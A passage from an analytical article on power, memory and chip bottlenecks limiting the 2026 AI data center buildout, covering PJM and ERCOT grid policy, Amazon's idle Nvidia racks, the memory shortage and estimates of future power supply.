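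PJM's one-time purchase has run into the same dispute. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, and the plants would be due by the year that begins in June 2032. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that FERC accepted most of the design on September 29 but suspended it for five months, largely because PJM had not shown that it would divide the bill fairly. PJM filed a new version a month later and hopes to start buying in March 2027.

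AI developers could easily cover the whole cost. At $555 a day, a megawatt costs about $203,000 a year, roughly 2 percent of what the same megawatt of computing earns in rent. But PJM can't charge them for it, because the states control retail prices, as the American Public Power Association explains. Even if a developer did pay, the power would be for 2032.

The next regular auction runs from December 9 to 15, 2026, and covers 2029/30. Consumer advocates from five states asked FERC in late November to postpone it until PJM takes data centers out of its forecast. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would harm reliability and that the cap would stop costs from rising further.

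### The queue in Texas

Texas relies more on prices than PJM does. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid, where plants earn money by selling energy and prices can climb very high when supply is tight. A data center must still be connected to the grid before it can benefit from this system.

When a large user applies to connect, engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out which upgrades the site needs and what they will cost, and the developer decides whether to go on. The engineers assume those upgrades exist when they study later applicants, so they may have to redo those studies if the first developer drops out. Works in Progress describes a wind farm that was already running when such a restudy raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

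Since a place in the queue costs next to nothing, developers apply before they have customers, and some apply in several places for one project. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests made on American grids since 2000. Each of these requests takes up engineers' time, which lengthens the queue and gives everyone else a reason to apply earlier.

In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid had requested 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record peak was 85.9 gigawatts. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Texas Tribune (2026). Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

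By then, ERCOT had begun replacing individual studies with a group study called Batch Zero. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results of Batch Zero's first sorting, from September 2026.

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier, conditionally accepted | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier, to be studied | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

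The sorting removed about 60 percent of the requested power. The requests left in the highest tier would still equal nearly three-quarters of the grid's record peak, which is now a little over 90 gigawatts. Clearing out speculative projects makes the queue a more accurate measure of demand and speeds up the studies, but it leaves far more demand than Texas can connect soon.

### The governor's pause

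Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed data centers. In June 2026 he told state officials to make developers pay for the grid equipment they need and to find ways to protect household bills, as Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) reports. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped Batch Zero the same day and also stopped giving permission to switch on new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

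Developers had to report who controls them, their demand for electricity and water, any generators on site, their cooling methods and their tax breaks. Abbott said officials must reject any project that didn't comply. The order did not ban construction. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) notes that it did not automatically affect existing data centers, and that projects in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid follow a different process.

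On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers. This made it harder for developers to avoid the pause by generating their own power, because a gas plant needs an air permit. In October, campaigners noticed that the agency's automated system was still approving some construction permits, and the agency shut the system down and asked for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

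The agency began issuing permits again in mid-November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. As of November 28, National Law Review had found no public sign that the separate pause on grid connections, which began nearly four months earlier, had been lifted.

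ERCOT has not published the audit's findings. It told regulators on November 5 that 93 percent of the 465 projects it had questioned had replied. ERCOT's two reports are due on December 10, one on which projects stay in Batch Zero and the other on the projects' effects on communities. The commission plans to discuss them a week later.

The delay may continue even if the audit finds no problems, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and promised to keep data center projects on hold until the legislature passes stricter laws. Opponents in both parties had complained of higher bills, polluted air and the use of scarce water. A developer's offer to pay more for electricity wouldn't address most of those complaints.

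### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

A site can stall without joining any queue. Project Jupiter, Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI, was going to generate its own power, but Oracle issued its force majeure notice because the gas pipeline was blocked. If the notice holds up, it excuses Oracle from a contract deadline.

Nobody outside the contract knows what Oracle would have paid to avoid sending it. At the rents that Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel discussed, 1.3 gigawatts of computing would bring in more than $1 billion a month. But a pipeline regulator doesn't sell approvals, and Oracle can't buy the gas from someone else until a pipeline reaches the site. The developer's switch to fuel cells doesn't solve this, because the fuel cells need the same pipeline.

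### Auctions for places in the queue

Works in Progress proposes letting developers pay for faster studies. A grid operator would study small groups of projects on a fast track several times a year. Projects in the ordinary yearly group could bid to join, and the highest bidders would get in, up to a fixed number. The rest would stay in the normal queue.

The operator could learn things from bids that it can't easily find out otherwise. A developer knows whether its site has endangered birds or angry neighbors, and it will bid less if it doubts it can build. Three large grid operators, including PJM, have already proposed fast tracks, but they choose projects by score. Works in Progress compares the present queue with fishing before the 1970s, when boats raced to catch a season's fish in a few days. Once fishermen could buy and sell quotas, the race ended and the most efficient boats did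 more of the fishing.

The analogy with fishing quotas is weaker than it looks, because a quota gives its owner a share of fish that are already in the sea, whereas a place on the fast track gives a developer an earlier study. If the study shows that the site needs a new transmission line, the developer still has to wait for it. In a survey that Works in Progress cites, power plant developers named the construction of transmission lines as the top cause of delay. An auction would have shortened the wait for valuable projects stuck behind speculative ones, but it would not have increased the supply of transformers.

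Auctioning grid connections also raises a fairness problem. Regulators chose the first-come rule in the early 2000s because they feared that utilities would favor their own power plants over independent ones. An auction might serve the public well when the bidders are power plants, since a plant earns more where the grid needs it, but an electricity user's bid reflects only what the connection is worth to that user. AI developers would outbid almost everyone, and factories or housing could wait longer. ITIF would rather speed up connections for everyone by tying part of what grid operators may charge to how much they shorten their studies.

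Grid operators could use the money from an auction to reduce household bills, which would address the complaint that led to the limits better than a free queue does.

Texas is trying fees instead of bids. Under a standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November, a large user would pay for all the equipment that connects it and make nonrefundable payments toward transmission. It would also owe a minimum bill based on the peak demand it signed up for, even if it used less. These charges would be expensive for a speculator with no customers but minor for an AI developer. However, the contract would not let a developer pay more to move ahead of another serious project.

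### Connecting sooner in return for cutting demand

The other proposal is to connect users earlier if they agree to draw less power from the grid at peak times. Operators build a grid to meet demand in a few extreme hours a year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress. A data center that switches to its own generators or slows its chips in the peak hours needs fewer new lines and plants.

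ERCOT already does something similar for power plants. It lets them connect before the upgrades are complete if they accept that it may reduce their output when lines are full. Works in Progress says this is a large part of why ERCOT's queue moves fastest. Elsewhere, developers request a guaranteed connection for 87 percent of the capacity in the queue, because plants lose their capacity payments without one. Data centers have no such payments to lose, so they should have less reason to refuse a connection that isn't guaranteed.

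The sacrifice looks small for an AI developer as long as the cuts stay within the 88 hours a year that Newkirk and colleagues thought worth accepting. PJM is less sure that AI sites will cut back. It writes that more than 90 percent of data center demand is continuous, and that the industry still has to provide evidence of how flexible its AI work is.

PJM has tried twice to make flexibility part of its rules. In 2025 it proposed requiring some new large users to accept power cuts. *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*, a PJM presentation (Horger 2025), recorded clear opposition to the requirement, and PJM revised the plan. A year later it asked FERC to let large users either bring new capacity with them or connect without it and accept cuts ahead of grid emergencies.

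FERC rejected both options on October 9, 2026, according to T&D World. It held that the rule on cuts would intrude on the states' control of retail prices and seemed to discriminate against large users. FERC approved only a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more. So a developer willing to make the trade could not, because FERC doubted that PJM had the right to offer it.

PJM made another attempt on November 16. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a 12-month study that would cover new data centers and new power plants together, along with transmission services for users that don't need a guaranteed supply at all times. PJM says the process should be twice as fast as the current one. If FERC agrees, the new services could begin in March 2027, but PJM expects to take the first applications for the faster study in late November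 2027. A data center in that first group would get its results near the end of 2028, and any new lines it needed could be built only after that.

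## Amazon's Nvidia racks bought before the power was ready

Chipmakers deliver on their own schedule, so a developer can own chips for a site that has no electricity yet. In October 2026, Business Insider reported that this had happened at Amazon, whose cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing to AI companies and many others.

*Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) recounts a report based on internal emails from August and on people who knew the sites. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 server racks that month, and one email projected another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future". Some American sites had floor space for more racks but not enough power to run them, so finished racks were stored in warehouses. At least one AWS team had no clear forecast of how its racks would get from the warehouse into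 a data center.

AWS used to take ownership of a rack only when the finished machine reached a data center. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership earlier in the supply chain, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* called keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed "best business practice" and said the company had systems to track it. Amazon denied that AWS lacked an overall plan for the racks but did not say how much equipment was unused, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

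Sunil's headline describes all $5 billion of servers as idle, which goes further than the evidence. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026) points out that the sums are what AWS expected to receive, not confirmed deliveries, and that nobody has published how many racks are in storage or how long they stay there.

Microsoft had described a similar problem a year earlier, in late 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was no longer the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying that a company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his situation. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning empty buildings that already have power and whatever else servers need. So he was short of finished buildings near a power supply,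 not just of electricity. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta could build far larger clusters if it could secure more energy, according to ruima, in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*.

### What a month in the warehouse costs

Whether or not Amazon ever stored $5 billion of racks at once, that figure is convenient for estimating the cost of leaving racks idle. At Epoch AI's capital recovery factor for servers, 0.24, $5 billion of racks costs $1.2 billion a year, or $100 million a month.

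To compare that with the electricity they would have used, one needs the number of racks. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, used a price of about $3.7 million for the previous model, the GB200 rack, and expected the GB300 to cost somewhat more. At $3.7 million, $5 billion buys about 1,350 racks, which hold 97,000 chips. A higher price would mean fewer racks and a smaller power bill. Nvidia's documentation, which IBTimes UK cites, puts a full rack's power needs at up to 142 kilowatts, so 1,350 racks would need about 192 megawatts. With the overhead, utilization and electricity price from Epoch AI's cost model, a month's bill comes to

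192 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 730 h ≈ 113 million kWh

113 million kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $9.5 million.

At 9.1 cents, the price ruima gives for American industry, the bill would be $10.3 million. If the racks also ran at full power every hour of the month, it would be $14.5 million.

| One month of $5 billion in racks | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of owning them, running or not | 100 |
| Electricity if they ran | 9.5 |
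| Rent if they ran, at $10 to $13 billion a year per gigawatt | 160 to 208 |

Owning the racks therefore costs about ten times as much as powering them. The $100 million may overstate what a month in storage costs the owner, because it is calculated as if the racks' five-year life had already started. A chip does not wear out in a warehouse, and if it could do the same five years of paid work starting a month later, the owner would lose only a month's return on the money. The factor of 0.24 implies an annual return of a little over 6 percent, which on $5 billion is about $27 million a month.

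But chips also lose value as better ones come out, whether or not they are switched on. At the 28 percent a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the racks would lose an average of $117 million in value each month of the first year, before counting any return on the money. The true cost of storage is probably closer to this figure than to $27 million, because Nvidia releases new generations quickly. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, also names outdated chips as a reason the big cloud companies would not want to fill warehouses. Even the $27 million is nearly three times the electricity bill.

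### What the stored racks reveal about power

The price of electricity can't explain why Amazon left racks switched off, because the racks would have earned more than their power cost even if electricity had been ten times as expensive. If the racks really did wait because of power, the sites could not get it at all, and offering more per kilowatt-hour would not have helped.

Each kilowatt-hour the site lacked would have cost a little over 8 cents and let the racks earn about $1.41 in rent. That $1.41 is the break-even electricity price for an owner that has already bought its chips. A stored rack uses no electricity, so electricity's share of its cost is zero even though it is idle for lack of power.

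At these values, Amazon should have been willing to spend a great deal on its own generators. The 1,350 racks and their cooling would need about 270 megawatts at peak, using Epoch AI's ratio. Generators of that size would cost about $540 million at the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly paid. The racks would earn that back in under four months, not counting fuel. Amazon stored racks instead, which suggests that it could not get generators running at those sites soon enough, or that it expected grid power before the generators could arrive.

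Amazon kept ordering racks even though, while others sat in a warehouse for lack of power, new ones added nothing to that month's computing. A buyer that keeps taking $3 billion of racks a month must expect to have power for them while they are still worth running, or fear that chips will be harder to get later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave support for the first explanation in July 2026, when he said the company was on track to have twice as much power capacity by the end of 2027 as it had in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026). Running $3 billion of new racks a month would take about 115 megawatts of new computing capacity every month, or 1.4 gigawatts a year, not counting cooling.

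Amazon could also have made room without new power. BloombergNEF, a research firm that Bryant cites, notes that operators can replace older chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's latest. One reason not to is the rent that older chips still earn. An H100 that needs 1,389 watts and rents for $2 an hour brings in $12.6 million a year per megawatt, which is within the usual range for AI computing of any age. Replacing H100s with a new rack that rents for the same amount per megawatt would cost millions and earn nothing extra. The swap makes more sense for a company that uses the chips itself and gains from the extra work the new ones do.

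### Buying early to be sure of chips

Buying racks early also reduces the risk that Amazon will have a powered building without racks. Amazon would lose $160 to $208 million in rent for each month a 192-megawatt site sat empty, but it would avoid that month's $100 million in rack costs and $9.5 million in electricity costs, for a net loss of about $50 to $100 million. Storing the racks for a month costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it saves Amazon one to two months of waiting for chips later.

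That is a plausible bet. TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* (2026) reports that AWS has committed to more than three million Nvidia chips for delivery before 2029, and that the first chips from the latest deal were due in the same quarter the companies announced it. A buyer who turned down deliveries might lose its place in the queue. Cloud companies can also lose customers if computing arrives late. Bryant gives the example of Nscale, a London startup with a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic. Anthropic may be able to end the deal without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates.

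Weak demand is a much less likely reason for the stored racks. Jassy told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not give Amazon enough capacity to meet this year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

Amazon can also afford to buy racks early. AWS had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the company's earnings call. Storing $5 billion of racks would therefore cost less than 1 percent of AWS's monthly sales. A smaller company would find it harder, since lenders have become less willing to finance projects whose hardware is waiting for a building, according to Sunil.

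This motive explains why Amazon owned racks before it needed them. It doesn't explain why sites with free floor space couldn't take them, so it only supplements Business Insider's account.

### Late buildings, and halls with space but no power

"Not enough power" can mean that the local utility has no more electricity to supply, or that it has plenty but the substation, switchgear or wiring needed to bring it to the racks is unfinished. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, defines "dark GPUs", an industry slang term, as chips that their owners have bought but can't fully use because of a lack of electricity, an unfinished building or a poorly designed system.

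A hall can also run out of power with most of its floor empty because new racks draw so much. Suppose an operator designed a hall for 100 racks of 40 kilowatts each. Its wiring can carry 4 megawatts, enough for 28 of the GB300 racks. The other 72 places stay empty, and an employee could truthfully report that the site had space but no power. The GB300 also needs liquid cooling, which a hall designed for older servers may not have.

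Labor shortages also cause delays. According to Infobae, an AWS infrastructure executive told his team that qualified plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers for the two or three years each project takes. A power plant next door would not speed up a site that is waiting for electricians. Bryant, citing the market intelligence firm Currence, reports that developers have not yet broken ground on half of the large data center projects announced for 2026.

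Nadella's remark about "warm shells" fits this reading better than the idea that the grid has no power left to supply. The evidence for Amazon is mixed. Business Insider's sources blamed power at some sites, but no published account identifies those sites, so outsiders can't tell how many were waiting for the utility and how many for Amazon's own contractors. The $100 million a month is the same in either case, but the remedy and how soon it can work are different.

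### Ordinary stock on its way to a site

Amazon's managers have explained the stored hardware by saying that the company typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center opens, according to Bryant. At $3 billion of deliveries a month, a one-month wait means $3 billion of racks in warehouses at any time, and a three-month wait means $9 billion. So Amazon could have a large stock even if everything were going to plan. A stock that grew from month to month would show that installation was falling behind, but Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

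The drop from $5 billion in August to $3 billion a month afterwards may have happened because Amazon started taking ownership of the racks earlier, so that August included some it would otherwise have received in September, though this is only a guess. The extra $2 billion equals about three weeks of deliveries at the later rate, and a wait of that length would be normal.

Jassy's remarks on the October earnings call also suggest short waits. He said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, and that customers took the capacity almost as fast as it went in. At that pace, the 97,000 chips in $5 billion of racks would take about 16 days to install. This estimate is favorable to Amazon, because his count probably includes chips that Amazon designs itself, and an average across AWS doesn't show how fast a site with no spare power can install chips. Still, $3 billion of racks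 a month would account for about a third of the chips AWS installs, so AWS could plausibly install them all if it could send them to sites that have power.

The best evidence against ordinary staging is the email from the AWS team that had no clear forecast, since staging requires a destination and a date. But one email doesn't show how common the problem was. The most likely explanation is that most of the racks were on their way to a site, while others waited for power or construction longer than Amazon had intended.

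Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that companies across the industry might be holding $200 to $300 billion of chips in storage or without power, Infobae reports. Amazon's racks do little to support that figure. If Amazon had received everything the emails projected from August to October and installed none of it, it would have held $11 billion of idle racks. It would take about eighteen companies in that position to reach the low end of his estimate, and few companies buy chips on Amazon's scale.

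## The 2026 memory shortage and whether chips or power run out first

While Amazon was storing racks that it lacked the electricity to run, chipmakers were struggling to get enough memory to build more. Memory is a good test of the cost-share argument because it was a modest part of the cost of AI computing until demand outran supply. By late 2026, the shortage had lasted long enough to show how far money could fix it.

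### From an eighth of the bill to nearly a third

Phones, computers and servers all use a kind of working memory called DRAM. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM stacked in thin layers beside the processor so that data reaches it much faster. NAND flash is a different product that keeps data when the power is off.

Dylan Patel traced the shortage back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and had stopped building factories. AI companies then began to release models that reason at length before they answer. These models keep a working record of the text they have processed, which takes up more memory the longer they reason. Patel said memory prices took about a year to reflect this demand, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Since a factory takes about two years to build, he expected no meaningful new supply until late 2027 or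 2028.

Meanwhile, the price of ordinary DRAM roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. Patel estimated in March 2026 that memory would take about 30 percent of that year's capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, or roughly $180 billion of $600 billion. Part of that appears to be Nvidia's markup on the memory in its chips.

Out of every $100 the companies spent, $30 went on memory. At the old price, a third as high, the same memory would have cost $10 and the whole purchase $80, making memory's share 12.5 percent. By the shortcut that economists used for the German gas cut, the right multiplier for a memory shortage is the average of the old and new shares, about 21 percent, rather than the old share alone.

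Later estimates are higher. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and NAND flash together at 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Prices kept rising after March, which probably explains much of the gap between 30 and 47 percent. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter, which would by itself raise memory's share of the total from 30 to 44 percent. The article also reports a rise of about 40 percent in the third quarter, which looks too high. According to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, the industry's DRAM revenue grew by 24.5 percent that quarter, so if prices had risen 40 percent, manufacturers would have shipped about a tenth less memory.

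TrendForce's forecast of 68 percent for 2027 also deserves some doubt. TrendForce expected the cloud companies' total capital spending to grow by half that year. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, including $102 on memory. That leaves $48 for everything else, down from $53, while other forecasters expect them to open many more data centers.

### AI companies outbid phone makers

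Samsung's revenue rose 127 percent and its operating profit rose 783 percent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Few new factories had opened, so most of the extra profit was scarcity rent, which buyers paid through higher prices.

At first, the money bought memory that would have gone into other products. Consumer devices accounted for more than half of demand when Patel spoke in March. Manufacturers have since been shifting capacity from phones and personal computers to servers, and the supply for personal computers may shrink in 2027, as 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports. Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, mostly in cheap models, where memory is a larger part of the cost and the maker has less profit to absorb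 higher memory prices. Samsung's analysts expect a fall of a little over 10 percent, so Patel may have overstated the drop.

This reallocation uses silicon inefficiently, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and an iPhone has 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so the memory for one H100 uses as much wafer area as the memory for 20 to 27 iPhones.

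AI developers could take memory from phone makers because both buy in the same market, and a phone maker that can't afford the price goes without. Data centers use only 3 to 4 percent of American power by Patel's figure, so in principle they could take far more electricity from other users. But households cut their use only a little when their bills rise, and they can't sell their place on the grid to a data center.

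Chip designers could also use less memory per chip, or a cheaper kind, but ordinary DRAM is a poor replacement for HBM. Patel calculated that a stack of HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. At 20 to 40 times less bandwidth, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

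Shorter stacks are more promising. IT之家 also reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers of memory instead of 12 on a coming chip, the Rubin Ultra. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50 percent more chips, though each gigabit would cost 10 to 20 percent more.

### How long memory stays short

Memory manufacturers expect the shortage to last for years. Samsung says the shortage will get worse in 2027 and last into 2028. It has already allocated all its 2027 production of HBM4, the current generation, and long-term contracts with ten large customers cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity. New generations of HBM also use larger chips with more layers, so the same factory produces less. SK Hynix, the other big Korean manufacturer, expects shortages until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

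TrendForce expects the shortage to ease sooner than memory makers claim. In November 2026 it forecast that prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028 as new factories open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. In its more pessimistic scenario for manufacturers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The head of the computer maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. Other analysts have warned that so much new capacity could cause a glut (Wang 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*; Howell 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*).

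Manufacturers have a reason to talk up demand, so their signed orders are better evidence than their forecasts. Customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). The two forecasts also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. TrendForce expects stable prices mainly because phone and computer buyers have stopped paying more. Prices could therefore level off in 2027 while AI companies still want more HBM than manufacturers can make.

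New factories may also take longer than two years. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that one of SK Hynix's new plants, a $13 billion project, won't start production until 2030. Even so, memory makers will probably respond faster than the power industry, since a new power plant in PJM takes about 44 months and many projects never get built.

### The smaller of two numbers

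A data center can run only as much computing as its chips or its connected power allows, whichever is less.

To compare chip supply with power supply, we can convert chips into the gigawatts needed to run them. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to get the power its site must supply, so a GB200 rated at 1,200 watts needs 3 kilowatts, and a million of them need 3 gigawatts. By this method, all the AI chips that the five largest manufacturers sold from 2022 to 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power at the same time.

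Industry totals can hide a shortage, because each site is limited by whichever it has less of, chips or power. If one developer has chips for 2 gigawatts and power for 1, and another has chips for 1 and power for 2, the industry has 3 gigawatts of each but can run only 2. Either company could gain by selling its surplus to the other, but moving chips takes time and moving power may be impossible.

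Chips and power can also substitute for each other a little. Meta's power caps let it use extra chips to make up for missing power, and a developer short of chips could run each chip at higher power. Patel said AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter, and that doubling this might get 20 percent more work out of each chip but would require more elaborate cooling. So a chip shortage could increase demand for power.

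### Patel's case that lithography becomes the limit

Patel expects the bottleneck in the chip supply chain to keep shifting. He named clean rooms, the dust-free halls inside chip factories, as the bottleneck for 2026 and 2027. By 2028 or 2029, he thinks it will be the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

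His calculation starts with the wafers needed to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The processors take about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. Memory and the other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time:

75 × 8,760 h × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

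2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines for each gigawatt of chips produced in a year. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines, and ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to a little over 100 by 2030. That gives about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

Three and a half lithography machines cost about $1.2 billion, and a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion. Even if the machines wore out after making chips for a single gigawatt, they would account for little more than 2 percent of the cost, and they actually last for years. Judged by its cost share, lithography should be even less of an obstacle than electricity.

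Patel nevertheless thinks money can't speed up ASML's production much. ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, whose specialists make each machine's mirrors and can't quickly be replaced or increased in number. He suggested that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later and then resell that right, but he doubted ASML would agree, since it has never raised prices by more than its machines improved.

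The 200-gigawatt ceiling is a rough estimate. Patel left out improvements in the speed of EUV machines, which would raise the ceiling, and a new way of making DRAM might reduce the need for EUV around the end of the decade. But phones, computers and ordinary servers will still need some of the machines. Chipmakers could also return to older processes that don't need EUV, but Patel thinks those chips would do much less work, because developers would have to split a model across more of them and data moves slowly between chips.

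### What his firm's own forecasts imply

Patel also argues that developers can get the power. He expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to use on-site generation. He also thinks enough batteries and peak-hour plants could free about 20 percent of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, although he concedes the regulation would be difficult.

Patel's ceiling covers only the computing equipment, so 200 gigawatts of chips would need 240 to 260 gigawatts at the site. His firm forecasts far less. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. If America keeps the 70 percent share of AI data centers that Patel says it has, the world would add about 120 gigawatts in 2030, about half of what the lithography machines would allow. The machines would become the limit only if other products used the other half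 or AI grew faster than his firm expects.

Even 84 gigawatts would be hard to supply. In the same forecast, the American grid adds about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity (what operators can count on at peak demand) a year, rising to a little over 20 by the end of the decade. Fewer than 10 gigawatts of new gas plants will open in each of 2026 and 2027. Even if data centers got all the new firm capacity in 2030, they would still need more than 60 gigawatts that year from on-site plants or agreements to cut their use at peak times.

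Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for on-site power plants, up from 12 a year earlier. But Patel's optimism about power depends on adding many times more capacity each year than the 3 gigawatts of computing that such plants will run by the end of 2026.

### Epoch AI's supply tally, checked

Epoch AI reached its estimate of months rather than years by adding up three sources of power and comparing the total with a need of 100 gigawatts by 2030. It deliberately set that need above its own projection for American AI data centers, which was 30 to 80 gigawatts.

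For gas, Epoch AI added up the planned output of two turbine manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, and got more than 200 gigawatts. At the rates the companies announced, 20 to 24 gigawatts a year for GE Vernova and 22 to 30 for Siemens, they would make about 246 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030. But both sell worldwide, and Epoch AI notes that American customers provided about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens'. At those shares, about 72 gigawatts would stay in the country. Grid planners count only about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity as available at peak, which leaves about 57 gigawatts.

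Forecasts of actual plants give a similar number. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* projects 55 to 65 gigawatts of new gas capacity on the American grid from 2025 to 2030, about twice what S&P projected before the data center boom.

Other customers have already ordered many of those turbines. GE Vernova said that only a small portion of its order book, which ran into 2028, was for data centers, while AI accounted for 65 percent of Siemens' recent orders. If AI developers got 65 percent of the 57 gigawatts, they would have 37 gigawatts. Epoch AI suggests that developers could buy more of the orders from other customers, but a utility that sold its turbine would have less power for the data centers on its own grid. Each turbine can therefore be counted only once, as either on-site power or new grid capacity.

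For solar, Epoch AI assumed that America would keep installing 40 gigawatts a year for five years. It then cut the 200-gigawatt total to 40 because panels produce power for only part of the day. That reduced figure still includes every panel installed in the country, whoever ordered it. It is also an average over the day. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that grid operators give new solar very little credit toward peak demand, which now comes near sunset. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give it none.

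The largest source is the spare capacity that data centers could use if they drew less at peak times. Epoch AI cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, spread over about 85 hours, and 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1 percent. This capacity comes from existing power plants, so it would shrink if plants closed or their owners contracted to serve a single data center.

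| Source | Epoch AI's figure for 2030 | After these checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW made worldwide | About 37 GW for American AI |
| Solar | 40 GW | Very little at peak demand |
| Cutting use at peak times | 76 to 126 GW | Up to 76 GW, if regulators allow it |

After these checks, the total reaches 100 gigawatts only if nearly all of the flexible demand becomes available. PJM has not yet won federal approval for a flexible-demand scheme. Without flexible demand, about 37 gigawatts of gas power would have to make up most of what remains.

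The tally leaves out the piston engines and fuel cells that developers have turned to since Epoch AI wrote. These make up much of the 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site AI power that Holbrook and colleagues counted. The orders can't simply be added to the 37 gigawatts, because some are for turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens, and off-grid sites need spare machines. But they support Epoch AI's conclusion better than its own figures do. Its hope that companies would find ways around the grid has so far held up better than its hope for flexible demand.

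### What Howden and Gartner found

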